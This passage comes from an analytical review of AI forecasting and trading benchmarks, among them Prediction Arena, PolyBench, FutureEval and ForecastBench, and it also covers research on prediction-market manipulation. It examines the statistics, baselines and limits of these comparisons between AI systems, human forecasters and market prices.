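The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, before fees, although this is within the margin of error of zero. Purchases at 90 cents or above gained 0.83%. Long shots lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally but gained 4.1% when each event did. They lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sport.

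An agent that avoids long shots may therefore do better than one that buys them, even if neither knows anything about the events. Avoiding long shots is a sensible policy for a trader, but it isn't evidence of insight into the news.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) also found that takers tended to pay too much for Yes across 41.6 million Kalshi trades. This gave makers an average profit of 1.91 cents per contract in markets about a single company or person and 0.82 cents in markets about broader matters such as share indices. But makers also risk trading with better-informed people. In February 2026, the price of Yes on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl fell from about 70 cents to 30 after a relative mentioned the family's plans and some of those who heard traded on them. A maker with a standing bid for Yes at 60 cents would probably have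 bought contracts from them that paid nothing when the market resolved No.

### Prediction Arena's results

In Prediction Arena, six AI models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026, with instructions to maximise profit. The prompt said they could do this by holding contracts until the outcome or by selling after a favourable price move. The models could only place orders that execute immediately, so they were always takers and paid the spread on every early sale.

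All six lost money on Kalshi. From 9 February, they also traded real money on Polymarket, where the losses were much smaller.

| Model | Kalshi return by 14 February | Kalshi return by 9 March | Points lost after 14 February | Share of settled Kalshi positions that made money | Polymarket return, 9 February to 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 8.8 | 30.9% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −4.4% | −20.0% | 15.6 | 51.9% | −1.9% |
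| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 8.6 | 48.0% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 18.7 | 41.0% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | 5.2 | 28.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 4.0 | 15.4% | 0% (no trades) |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to skill rather than luck, mainly to the accuracy of each model's first bet on a market. They found no link between performance and how much research a model did. But they report no significance tests, and six accounts are too few to establish what causes success.

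The final ranking looks fairly stable because it includes the losses from the first phase. GLM-4.7 overtook Grok 4.20 for first place, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from joint second to fourth, and the bottom two stayed in place. The second phase alone nearly reverses the first phase's order. The two models that did worst in the first phase lost the least in the second, and two of the best three lost the most. Some models may have lost less because they traded less.

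Whether Grok 4.20 appeared to beat the market depended on when the test ended. In an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, it gained 10.9%. In the main test, it was up 15.5% on 6 February but finished down 20%. It lost 9% within a few hours on 11 February, when several related bets failed together.

Weather markets made up 71% to 97% of settled positions in the Kalshi test, depending on the model. Crosier's study of temperature markets, discussed in the previous section, found Kalshi's prices more accurate than the best single public forecast. An agent that bet on a public forecast whenever the forecast disagreed with the price would therefore usually have been trading against better information.

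### Why were the losses smaller on Polymarket?

Zhang and colleagues write that the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi from 9 February to 9 March, compared with 1.1% on Polymarket in the same period. The Kalshi figure is wrong. It matches the average loss over the full 57 days for five of the models, excluding Grok 4.1 Fast. All six models lost an average of 24.0% of their starting money over the 57 days, with 13.8 percentage points lost by 14 February and about 10 points afterwards. Their average loss from 9 February to 9 March was therefore about 10 points plus whatever they lost between 9 and 14 February.

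That is still far more than 1.1%, but the Polymarket figure includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades. The other five models made 481 trades in 28 days, or about 17 a day, while the six models on Kalshi made about 51 a day. Return on the whole account is also a poor measure of the bets if most of the account stays in cash. An agent that bets $100 of its $10,000 and loses the whole bet has a return of −1%. GLM-4.7 lost only 0.1% on Polymarket even though barely one in ten of its settled positions made money, which suggests that its bets were small or that it bought cheap contracts and a few paid off.

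The wider choice of markets on Polymarket may also have mattered, since agents on Kalshi could trade in only 29 series. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models chose better markets or Polymarket's prices were easier to beat. A fairer comparison would report the return on money staked and give the agents the same kinds of question on both exchanges.

### Why paper trading flatters agents

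Zhang and colleagues report that exchanges frequently rejected their agents' real orders because nobody was offering contracts at the chosen price. Their four newer models placed simulated orders, which always succeeded.

In the thin order book above, a simple paper-trading system might let the agent buy 1,000 contracts at 0.55 and record an expected gain of $50, although the real limit was $9. The system might also let it buy another 1,000 at the same price an hour later, because simulated purchases do not use up anyone's offers.

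Failed orders also tend to be the ones an agent would most like to fill. If good news for Yes comes out, sellers withdraw their cheap offers before a slow agent can buy in the real market, but if bad news comes out, the offers stay and the agent's order fills. A paper-trading system that uses prices from a few minutes ago fills the order in both cases.

The paper trading in Prediction Arena was too brief to show how large this advantage is. After three days, returns on Kalshi ranged from −4.1% for GLM-5 to +1.2% for GPT-5.4, which had made five trades. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Zhang and colleagues warn that chance can explain a 5% difference in returns over so short a period.

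Better simulations use the full order book. *PredictionMarketBench*, the backtest by Arora and Malpani, also includes an agent that trades at random, which pays spreads and fees too. If the random trader makes the same number of trades as the agent being tested, of the same size and in the same markets, the difference between their profits measures skill better than the tested agent's profit alone. Prediction Arena had no random-trading baseline.

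### PolyBench

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated trades against recorded Polymarket order books. It recorded prices, offers and news for 38,666 markets between 6 and 12 February 2026, but only 5,097 of them had news, an order book and a result in time for scoring. Seven AI models received the same information and could bet or skip. To bet, a model had to give a confidence of at least 60%. The simulation then staked $10 multiplied by that confidence, buying contracts from the cheapest offer upwards.

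MiMo-V2-Flash gained 17.6% of the money staked and Gemini 3 Flash gained 6.2%. The other five models lost between 9.2% and 25.2%. Accuracy did not determine the ranking by profit. Gemini was right on 75% of its bets and MiMo on 62%, but MiMo earned more. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 58%, only four points below MiMo, and lost 17.8%.

The two gains may be luck. Cheng and colleagues report each model's Sharpe ratio, here the average return per trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Multiplying this ratio by the square root of the number of trades gives the average's distance from zero in standard errors. MiMo's ratio was 0.02 and Gemini's was 0.01. Even if each model had bet on all 5,100 or so markets and the results were independent, their averages would be only about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero. MiMo's profit also depended on a few successful long shots that returned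 more than ten times the stake.

Some of the losses are harder to explain by luck. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 had ratios between −0.17 and −0.22, which would be at least five standard errors below zero after only 1,000 independent trades.

### The World Cup

The 2026 football World Cup provided a clearer example of similar forecasts leading to different profits. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) describes a test, WC2026-Agents, in which four AI models forecast each of the 104 matches about 24 hours before kick-off. Each model could also bet up to $100 of imaginary money per match at bookmakers' odds.

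All four rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches, and their Brier scores were close. The score adds up the squared errors for a match's three possible results, so giving each result an equal chance scores 0.667. None of the four beat the bookmakers' odds, which scored 0.469.

| Model | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
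| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 0.471 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |

Claude and Grok had nearly the same Brier score, but Claude had the worst return and Grok the best. Claude often bet on draws and underdogs because it estimated that they were more likely than the odds implied. Grok almost always backed the favourite. Gemini had the worst Brier score and still made money.

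Grok's return took no special skill. Ding and colleagues calculate that betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, a return of 10.0%. Favourites won more often in this tournament than the odds implied, but that may also have been luck, since the standard error of the return on those 104 bets is roughly 7 percentage points. In a tournament with more upsets, Claude might have come first with the same forecasts and approach.

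In Ding and colleagues' results, Grok gained 33% betting against the favourite, although it made only five such bets. This contradicts their conclusion that these bets lost money for every model. Most of the odds they used were also one bookmaker's opening odds, which might not have been available when a model placed its bet.

### The midpoint is a poor yardstick in a thin market

Thin trading also affects tests in which agents only state probabilities, because many of these tests use the midpoint as the market's forecast. In the order book above, the agent's purchase of 300 contracts raises the midpoint from 0.525 to 0.56, although nothing has happened to make the event more likely. Someone could also move the price on purpose.

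Random errors in the midpoint make agents look better relative to the market than they are. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the agent's forecasts, they worsen the market's Brier score by the average of their squares. Errors of about 5 percentage points add 0.0025 to the agent's measured lead, nearly as much as GPT-5's lead of 0.003 over the market in Prophet Arena.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that Foresight Arena's midpoints may be noisy when liquidity is low, so they choose markets with high trading volume. This should help, but a market with high past volume can still have a wide spread when the organisers record the price. Its price can also be poorly calibrated. Bürgi and colleagues found that long shots were overpriced even in the fifth of Kalshi contracts with the most trading.

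A tester could instead compare the forecast with prices at which someone could trade. The tester would calculate the edge against the ask if the forecast is above the ask, and against the bid if it is below the bid. A forecast between the two would score zero. In the original order book, an honest forecast of 0.60 would have an expected edge of 0.0025 over the ask of 0.55, compared with 0.0056 over the midpoint. Honest forecasting would still be the best strategy, although an agent whose true belief was inside the spread could report any other number inside it without penalty.

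### How much can skill earn?

A thin market also limits how much a good forecaster can make. In the example, the agent should stop after 300 contracts because the next one costs 62 cents and is worth only 60. Its expected gain is $9 before fees, whether it has $1,000 or $1 million. That is 0.9% of the smaller account and less than 0.001% of the larger one, so the percentage return depends on how much money the tester provides.

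If the best ask had been 0.62 from the start, the agent could not have bought at a profit and would have earned nothing, even if its forecast of 0.60 was more accurate than the midpoint. A lack of profit is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks skill.

PolyBench shows the same limit with real order books. As Cheng and colleagues raised the basic stake from $10 to $1,000, the returns of the two profitable models shrank sharply. MiMo's returns held up fairly well to $500, but Gemini's fell sooner. An agent can look profitable with $10 bets but be useless to someone who wants to invest thousands.

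Prediction Arena's accounts may have been large enough for thin markets to matter. Zhang and colleagues say their agents' positions were small relative to the markets, but an agent could put up to $1,500 into one market. In the data Bürgi and colleagues collected up to April 2025, the median Kalshi contract attracted only $8,982 over its whole life. Trading on Kalshi has grown a great deal since, and some of the 29 series were probably much busier than the median. Still, the rejected orders suggest the agents sometimes tried to buy more contracts than anyone was offering.

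## What have live evaluations found, and how far do the results generalise?

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate in live tests as the best human forecasters, but no live test had shown any of them to be clearly more accurate than market prices. Most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve within a few months, and some of the largest tests consist mainly of sports questions.

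### Bots against professional forecasters

FutureEval offers the clearest comparison with people, because bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same weeks. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another, using the median on yes-or-no questions. The bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Equal probabilities give a score of zero. If the professionals gave that outcome 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20.

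| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots did not gain on the professionals in the first four seasons, but then almost closed the gap. The change between Q2 2025 (93 questions) and spring 2026 (99 questions) is far too large to be luck.

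For summer 2026, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. This does not prove that they are equally good, because a p-value that high with a gap of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either the professionals or the bots could really be 6 points better. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise.

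In spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The average scores were close because the bots won by larger margins. Slight overconfidence by the professionals could produce this pattern. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the professionals say 95% while the bots say 90%. The bots score 5 points lower than the professionals if the event happens and 69 points higher if it doesn't, so they come out 2 points ahead on average.

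Individual professionals did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. One likely reason is that the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so each forecast already drew on the group's thinking. The bots had an hour and a half and worked separately, so there was more to gain from combining their forecasts. The best bot scored −4.51 against the professional team in spring, while Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots made the team worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The near-tie was between the professional team and a team of leading bots, so someone who relied on one bot would probably get less accurate forecasts.

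The bots' results also varied with the type of question. In spring they scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 21 numerical ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are too small for firm conclusions. The format of numerical questions can also favour bots. If the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot can raise its score without any insight into the event by putting no probability on fractional values. People have to draw their forecasts on a screen, so they can't easily do the same. Metaculus changes the format when it notices the problem.

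The Metaculus Cup is also open to both people and bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. The season was still under way, and the order near the top of a large contest depends heavily on luck. De Neufville had written a year earlier that AI could not match the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he now works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

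### ForecastBench's claim of parity

ForecastBench results also showed AI systems quickly catching up with superforecasters. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reported Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems, from Cassi AI and xAI. In July, the institute announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

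The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a small sample can leave a real difference undetected. By Dominus's count, the superforecasters' score depends on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. The two groups are weighted equally, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question. A few surprising outcomes among the 57 could change the comparison.

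AI systems caught up with superforecasters first on dataset questions, which software generates from public databases. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this happened in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions. The leaderboard gives an early measure of skill, because an entry can join after 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually within about ten days. The measure is also narrow, because it covers only dataset questions.

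The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement than dataset questions, which reward looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before. It therefore emphasised that Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters on market questions as well. An anonymous entry also ranked above them. Good Judgment replied that the two types of question overlap. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases would help a great deal in answering these questions.

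The institute said in the same announcement that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that the rankings might change as more questions resolved.

### The frozen human baseline

The institute has compared every AI system with the superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment objects that these forecasts are two years old, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated them, whereas they normally work as a team and update their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, found in randomised trials that teams were consistently more accurate than individuals.

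Working alone probably made the superforecasters less accurate, but ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's. The baseline is thus harder to beat than one superforecaster and probably easier to beat than a superforecasting team. A reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues objected that it was unfair to compare one AI model with the median of a human crowd.

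FutureEval avoids most of Good Judgment's objections because its professionals answer new questions each season and can discuss them. It still found no clear gap between professionals and bots in 2026, so the frozen baseline alone is unlikely to explain the parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment cited Metaculus' finding that professionals led the bots "by a large margin", but that finding covers only the seasons up to mid-2025. Good Judgment also reports that AI models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but it admits that the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

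The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published any results from that round by early December. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to "merely reset the clock" and would prefer a continuing contest with updates, a mix of time horizons and questions from real decision-makers.

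### Comparing scores on different questions

The larger problem with an old baseline is that people and AI systems answered different questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. Raw Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. For example, the market price scored 0.077 on ForecastBench's market questions but 0.187 in Prophet Arena.

ForecastBench corrects for this by adjusting scores for question difficulty. On market questions, according to Dominus, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price. In simplified form, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus that of the market price, so lower is better. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.090 on questions where the price scored 0.100, and an AI system later scored 0.065 on questions where the price scored 0.070. The AI system has the better raw score,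 but the superforecasters have the better adjusted score, at −0.010 compared with −0.005.

This works well when an outcome surprises everyone, because the surprise raises both scores and largely cancels. It assumes, however, that market prices were equally good in both periods. If p is the forecast, b the price and q the true probability, the expected value of the adjusted score is:

(p − q)² − (b − q)²

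The second term depends on the market's accuracy. If prices were typically 8 points from the true probability in 2024 and 5 points from it in 2026, that term would shrink from 0.0064 to 0.0025, and a forecaster whose skill had not changed would look 0.0039 worse in 2026. Comparisons over time would therefore understate the skill of today's AI systems if markets have become more accurate, and overstate it if they have become less accurate. The mix of sources matters for the same reason, because prices on Polymarket and crowd forecasts on sites such as Metaculus are unlikely to be equally accurate.

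Time to resolution may also differ between the superforecasters' questions and the AI systems' questions. The superforecasters' questions have had two years to resolve, while an AI system can appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. This could affect the comparison even after the adjustment, because a forecaster's advantage over the market can change with the time to resolution.

Dataset questions have no market price, so testers must estimate their difficulty another way, such as from other forecasters' scores. That works best when some of the same forecasters answer both old and new questions. Developers retire models quickly, so fewer models answer questions from both 2024 and 2026, which makes comparisons between those years less reliable. FutureEval doesn't need to adjust for difficulty when it compares bots with professionals in the same season.

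### AI against market prices

Prophet Arena gives an earlier reading, from events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events and highlighted five:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average payout per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 (± 0.006) | $0.943 (± 0.042) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (± 0.005) | $0.864 (± 0.052) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 (± 0.006) | $0.909 (± 0.101) |
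| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 (± 0.007) | $0.883 (± 0.053) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (± 0.008) | $0.805 (± 0.040) |
| Market price | 0.187 (± 0.006) | $0.899 (± 0.043) |

GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market. Each model's forecasts were also used to place an imaginary $1 bet on every contract, on whichever side the forecast implied was better value. Every model lost money on these bets.

The payout in the market's own row should be the result of buying Yes on every contract, because the betting rule buys Yes when both sides offer equal value, and they always do when the market's prices are used as the forecast. Buying Yes on every contract lost about 10%. GPT-5 lost less than this, but Grok 4, Gemini and Llama lost more. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that the leading models consistently beat the market on returns.

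A test on the 2026 World Cup found a similar result with newer models that could search the web. In *WorldCup Arena*, a separate test from WC2026-Agents, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict all 104 matches before kick-off, between 10 June and 19 July. Each model received regularly updated files on both teams and the bookmaker's handicap, a head start in goals for the weaker side. On average, the models predicted the right result (win, draw or loss over 90 minutes) 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for picking the bookmaker's favourite in every match.

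The models backed the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. All six predicted the same result in 76% of matches, so a majority vote raised accuracy only slightly, to 65.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on a points system that also covered scores and goals. Wang and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was by drawing random samples of the matches, and Claude finished first in only 54% of the samples. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was 22 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to +94, so one tournament has too few matches to rank models this close together.

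Two of the paper's criticisms of the models are weaker than they look. The first is that they were too cautious about draws, since each predicted between 8 and 14 when 27 occurred. But a model that can name only one result should name the most likely one, and a draw is seldom the most likely even when it has a 26% chance. Even a forecaster who knew every true probability would predict fewer draws than occur. The second is that accuracy fell from 86.5% in the round of 32 to 8.3% in the semi-finals, even though the models had the most information by then. The semi-final figure covers only two matches and means that one of 12 predictions was right.

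### Do newer models forecast better?

The bots' rapid progress in FutureEval seems to conflict with the results of *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026), which gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without news or search tools. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency of Yes. Neither newer versions nor more expensive models were significantly better, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

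This study is a backtest with a weak control for memory. Li and colleagues treat events that resolved after 30 June 2025 as unknown to the models, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models. They did not compare the forecasts with market prices, so the study cannot show how much better a forecaster with access to news would have done.

The lack of search probably explains much of the conflict. A model that cannot read the news has to rely on general knowledge, and a newer model may not know much more that is relevant. Even with search, Metaculus found modest differences between models when it gave 65 of its own bots the same simple prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first in spring 2026 with an average peer score of 11.3, but the much older o3 came fourth with 8.5, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Longer reasoning did help, with the version that reasoned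 for longer scoring better in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested.

More elaborate bots have since overtaken these simple ones. The best simple bot finished 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, runs several research tools at once, takes screenshots of the pages that will be used to resolve each question, and combines repeated forecasts. Cassi's system on ForecastBench breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it and merges the forecasts of several models. In a survey, the ten highest-placed bot makers who replied all reported using GPT-5.2 or a later version, so the recent gains probably come from both newer models and better systems around them.

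A good score therefore measures the performance of a whole system and does not show which part produced it. The system also often changes during a season, because FutureEval lets developers update their bots.

### The effect of timing

In Prophet Arena, several leading models were more accurate than the market price when resolution was far off, but the market was more accurate close to resolution. The same model could therefore rank above the market in a benchmark that collects forecasts a week ahead and below it in one that collects them a few hours ahead.

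Time pressure also differs between tests. ForecastBench entrants have 24 hours to answer 500 questions, so an expensive system must either do less work on each question or cost a great deal to run. FutureEval opens a new question every two hours, so a bot can concentrate on one at a time.

### Parity claims from backtests

Claims that AI had matched human forecasters appeared well before the live results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses by Metaculus, gives reasons to doubt several of them. It describes one backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which an AI system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. The AI system scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling, a statistical correction for forecasts that are consistently too extreme or too cautious. The researchers corrected only the AI system's forecasts, and its search results may have included later information. Another backtest,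 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, gave an AI system 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. The live results of 2026 are better evidence because leaked outcomes cannot explain them.

### Reports of large trading profits

Some AI developers say they have already beaten the markets by a wide margin. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports claims from two founders, both of whom Alexander believes. One told him that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and the other said that his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

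If the first account is accurate, luck is a poor explanation. A trader who buys at fair prices and adds no money has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, whatever the strategy. But Alexander gives no trading records, so readers cannot check whether the founder added money or how many other accounts he ran. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about them, and successful founders often have a product to sell.

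Even a genuine profit might not come from good forecasts. A fast program can buy after a result appears online but before other traders notice it, or exploit price differences between exchanges. Reported profits are therefore much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a live test with a fixed list of questions, published in full. Prediction Arena, the one detailed public record of AI models trading real money, found that all six of its models lost money on Kalshi.

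### What a good score shows about an agent

A good score in these tests shows that an agent can find relevant information and turn it into a sensible probability for the kinds of question in the test. Of the 1,367 events in Prophet Arena, 76% were about sport, 8% about entertainment and 7% about politics. Sports questions come with long statistical records and public betting odds, which most political crises lack. Yang and colleagues gave the categories more equal weight and found similar patterns, but only about 96 events were political. If scores varied as much among those events as in the whole set, the margin of error would be about 0.023, more than seven times GPT-5's lead over the market. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the models beat the market on politics.

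Results by subject can be unstable. In the September study, Claude Opus 4.1 had its best score on geopolitics (0.102), which was Opus 4.6's worst subject (0.229). Both scores come from the same 34 questions, so the difference may be weak evidence of how well either model understands world affairs.

Most live results also concern the near future. FutureEval's spring questions opened from January and resolved by May. Things usually stay as they are over such a short time, and Metaculus instructs its bots, in its standard prompt, to give extra weight to the status quo. Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions that season resolved to No. An approach that works over three months may work badly over ten years, because much more can change. Testing ten-year forecasts properly would take ten years, and the agent would be obsolete long before the results came in.

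The choice of topics also limits how far the results generalise. Exchanges list events that people want to bet on and whose outcomes are clear enough to settle payments. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which data are often scarce. Some of those questions would be hard to score. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, even though it had written or selected them itself.

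Many useful questions are also conditional, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Prediction markets rarely offer them, partly because the exchange has to refund everyone if the condition is not met. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports, from conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a new test.

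Decisions often depend on cause and effect, which is harder still. A crash might be more likely if a certain party wins, but only because a weak economy both helps that party and leads to a crash. An agent could forecast that conditional probability perfectly and still give bad advice about how to vote. Nobody can score a causal forecast about a real election, because the election happens only once. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

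Good scores on elections, prices and football matches may also fail to carry over to forecasts about AI itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, although some experts Alexander consulted do not think that AI is a special case.

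## Can someone move the price that agents are measured against?

Anyone with enough money can move a market price for a few minutes, and in a quiet market part of the change can last for weeks. This changes the baseline that testers compare forecasts with, though not the event itself. It can also mislead agents that read the price and distort the value of trading accounts. These problems are more serious when other traders are slow to push the price back.

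### Why manipulation should fail

Many economists have expected price manipulation to fail because other traders profit by correcting it. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and someone sells Yes contracts until the price falls from 60 cents to 46. A trader who knows the true chance can then buy at 46 cents and expect to make 14 cents per contract. These purchases push the price back up, and the manipulator loses money because they sold contracts for less than they were worth.

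*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which other traders are unsure what price a manipulator wants. They allow for the manipulator's usual bias, so that bias has no effect on prices. An unpredictable manipulator also makes it more profitable to be well informed, so more traders gather information, which can make prices more accurate on average.

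*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an earlier laboratory test of manipulation by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. Some traders also received a bonus for a higher median price, but the rest allowed for this and the manipulation had no effect.

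Those manipulators still lost money on bad trades, which gave them a reason to hold back. Deck and colleagues removed that reason by telling their manipulators the true outcome, giving them plenty of cash, and paying them only for misleading people who used the market to make forecasts. These manipulators succeeded. An AI developer who values publicity more than trading profit would have similar incentives. But the experiment had only one session with manipulators, and they mainly distorted the prices of completed trades. The posted bids and asks remained informative, which suggests that testers should use the midpoint between them instead of the last traded price.

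### Attempts to move real prices

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the races. The bets visibly moved the odds, but other gamblers hardly reacted on average. Horse races may be unusually hard to manipulate because regular gamblers have seen many similar races and probably agree on roughly what the odds should be.

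Political markets have also recovered quickly. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales on the exchange TradeSports cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found that the effect was no longer statistically detectable three minutes after the sales ended. After a 13-point fall that September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

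Rhode and Strumpf also studied New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers often accused them of distorting the odds, though no one can know how many of the accusations were true. After an accusation in a presidential race, prices usually returned to near their earlier level within days. Across presidential, state and city races together, prices were still slightly raised five days after alleged attempts to help Democrats.

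In 2000, one of the two researchers made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The researcher used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the trades contained no information about the election. They moved prices by about 4% on average. Half of the effect disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve, although the trades took place late in the evening, when few people were watching.

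Rhode and Strumpf conclude that political markets are difficult and expensive to manipulate for more than a short time. But a brief manipulation may be enough to affect an evaluation if the tester records the price only once. The October 2004 trader invested about $20,000 and got widespread press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000.

### A randomised experiment on Manifold

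The largest experiment found that manipulation can last much longer. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where people trade in a currency called mana. At the time, users could not exchange mana for cash but could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity.

Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They placed bets that pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in the first group and down by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the groups must come from the bets or from chance.

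| Time after the bet | Gap between markets pushed up and down | 95% margin of error | Share of the shock remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | – | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | ± 0.9 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | ± 1.8 | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | ± 2.6 | 56% |

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model in which traders avoid large risks. In one simulation, 11 traders have probability estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%. The traders reverse only about 40% of the change, because none of them wants to bet enough to reverse it fully. They reverse even less if they treat the new price as evidence about the event. The price recovers more fully when there are more traders or when they agree more closely.

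The results from different kinds of market broadly fit the model:

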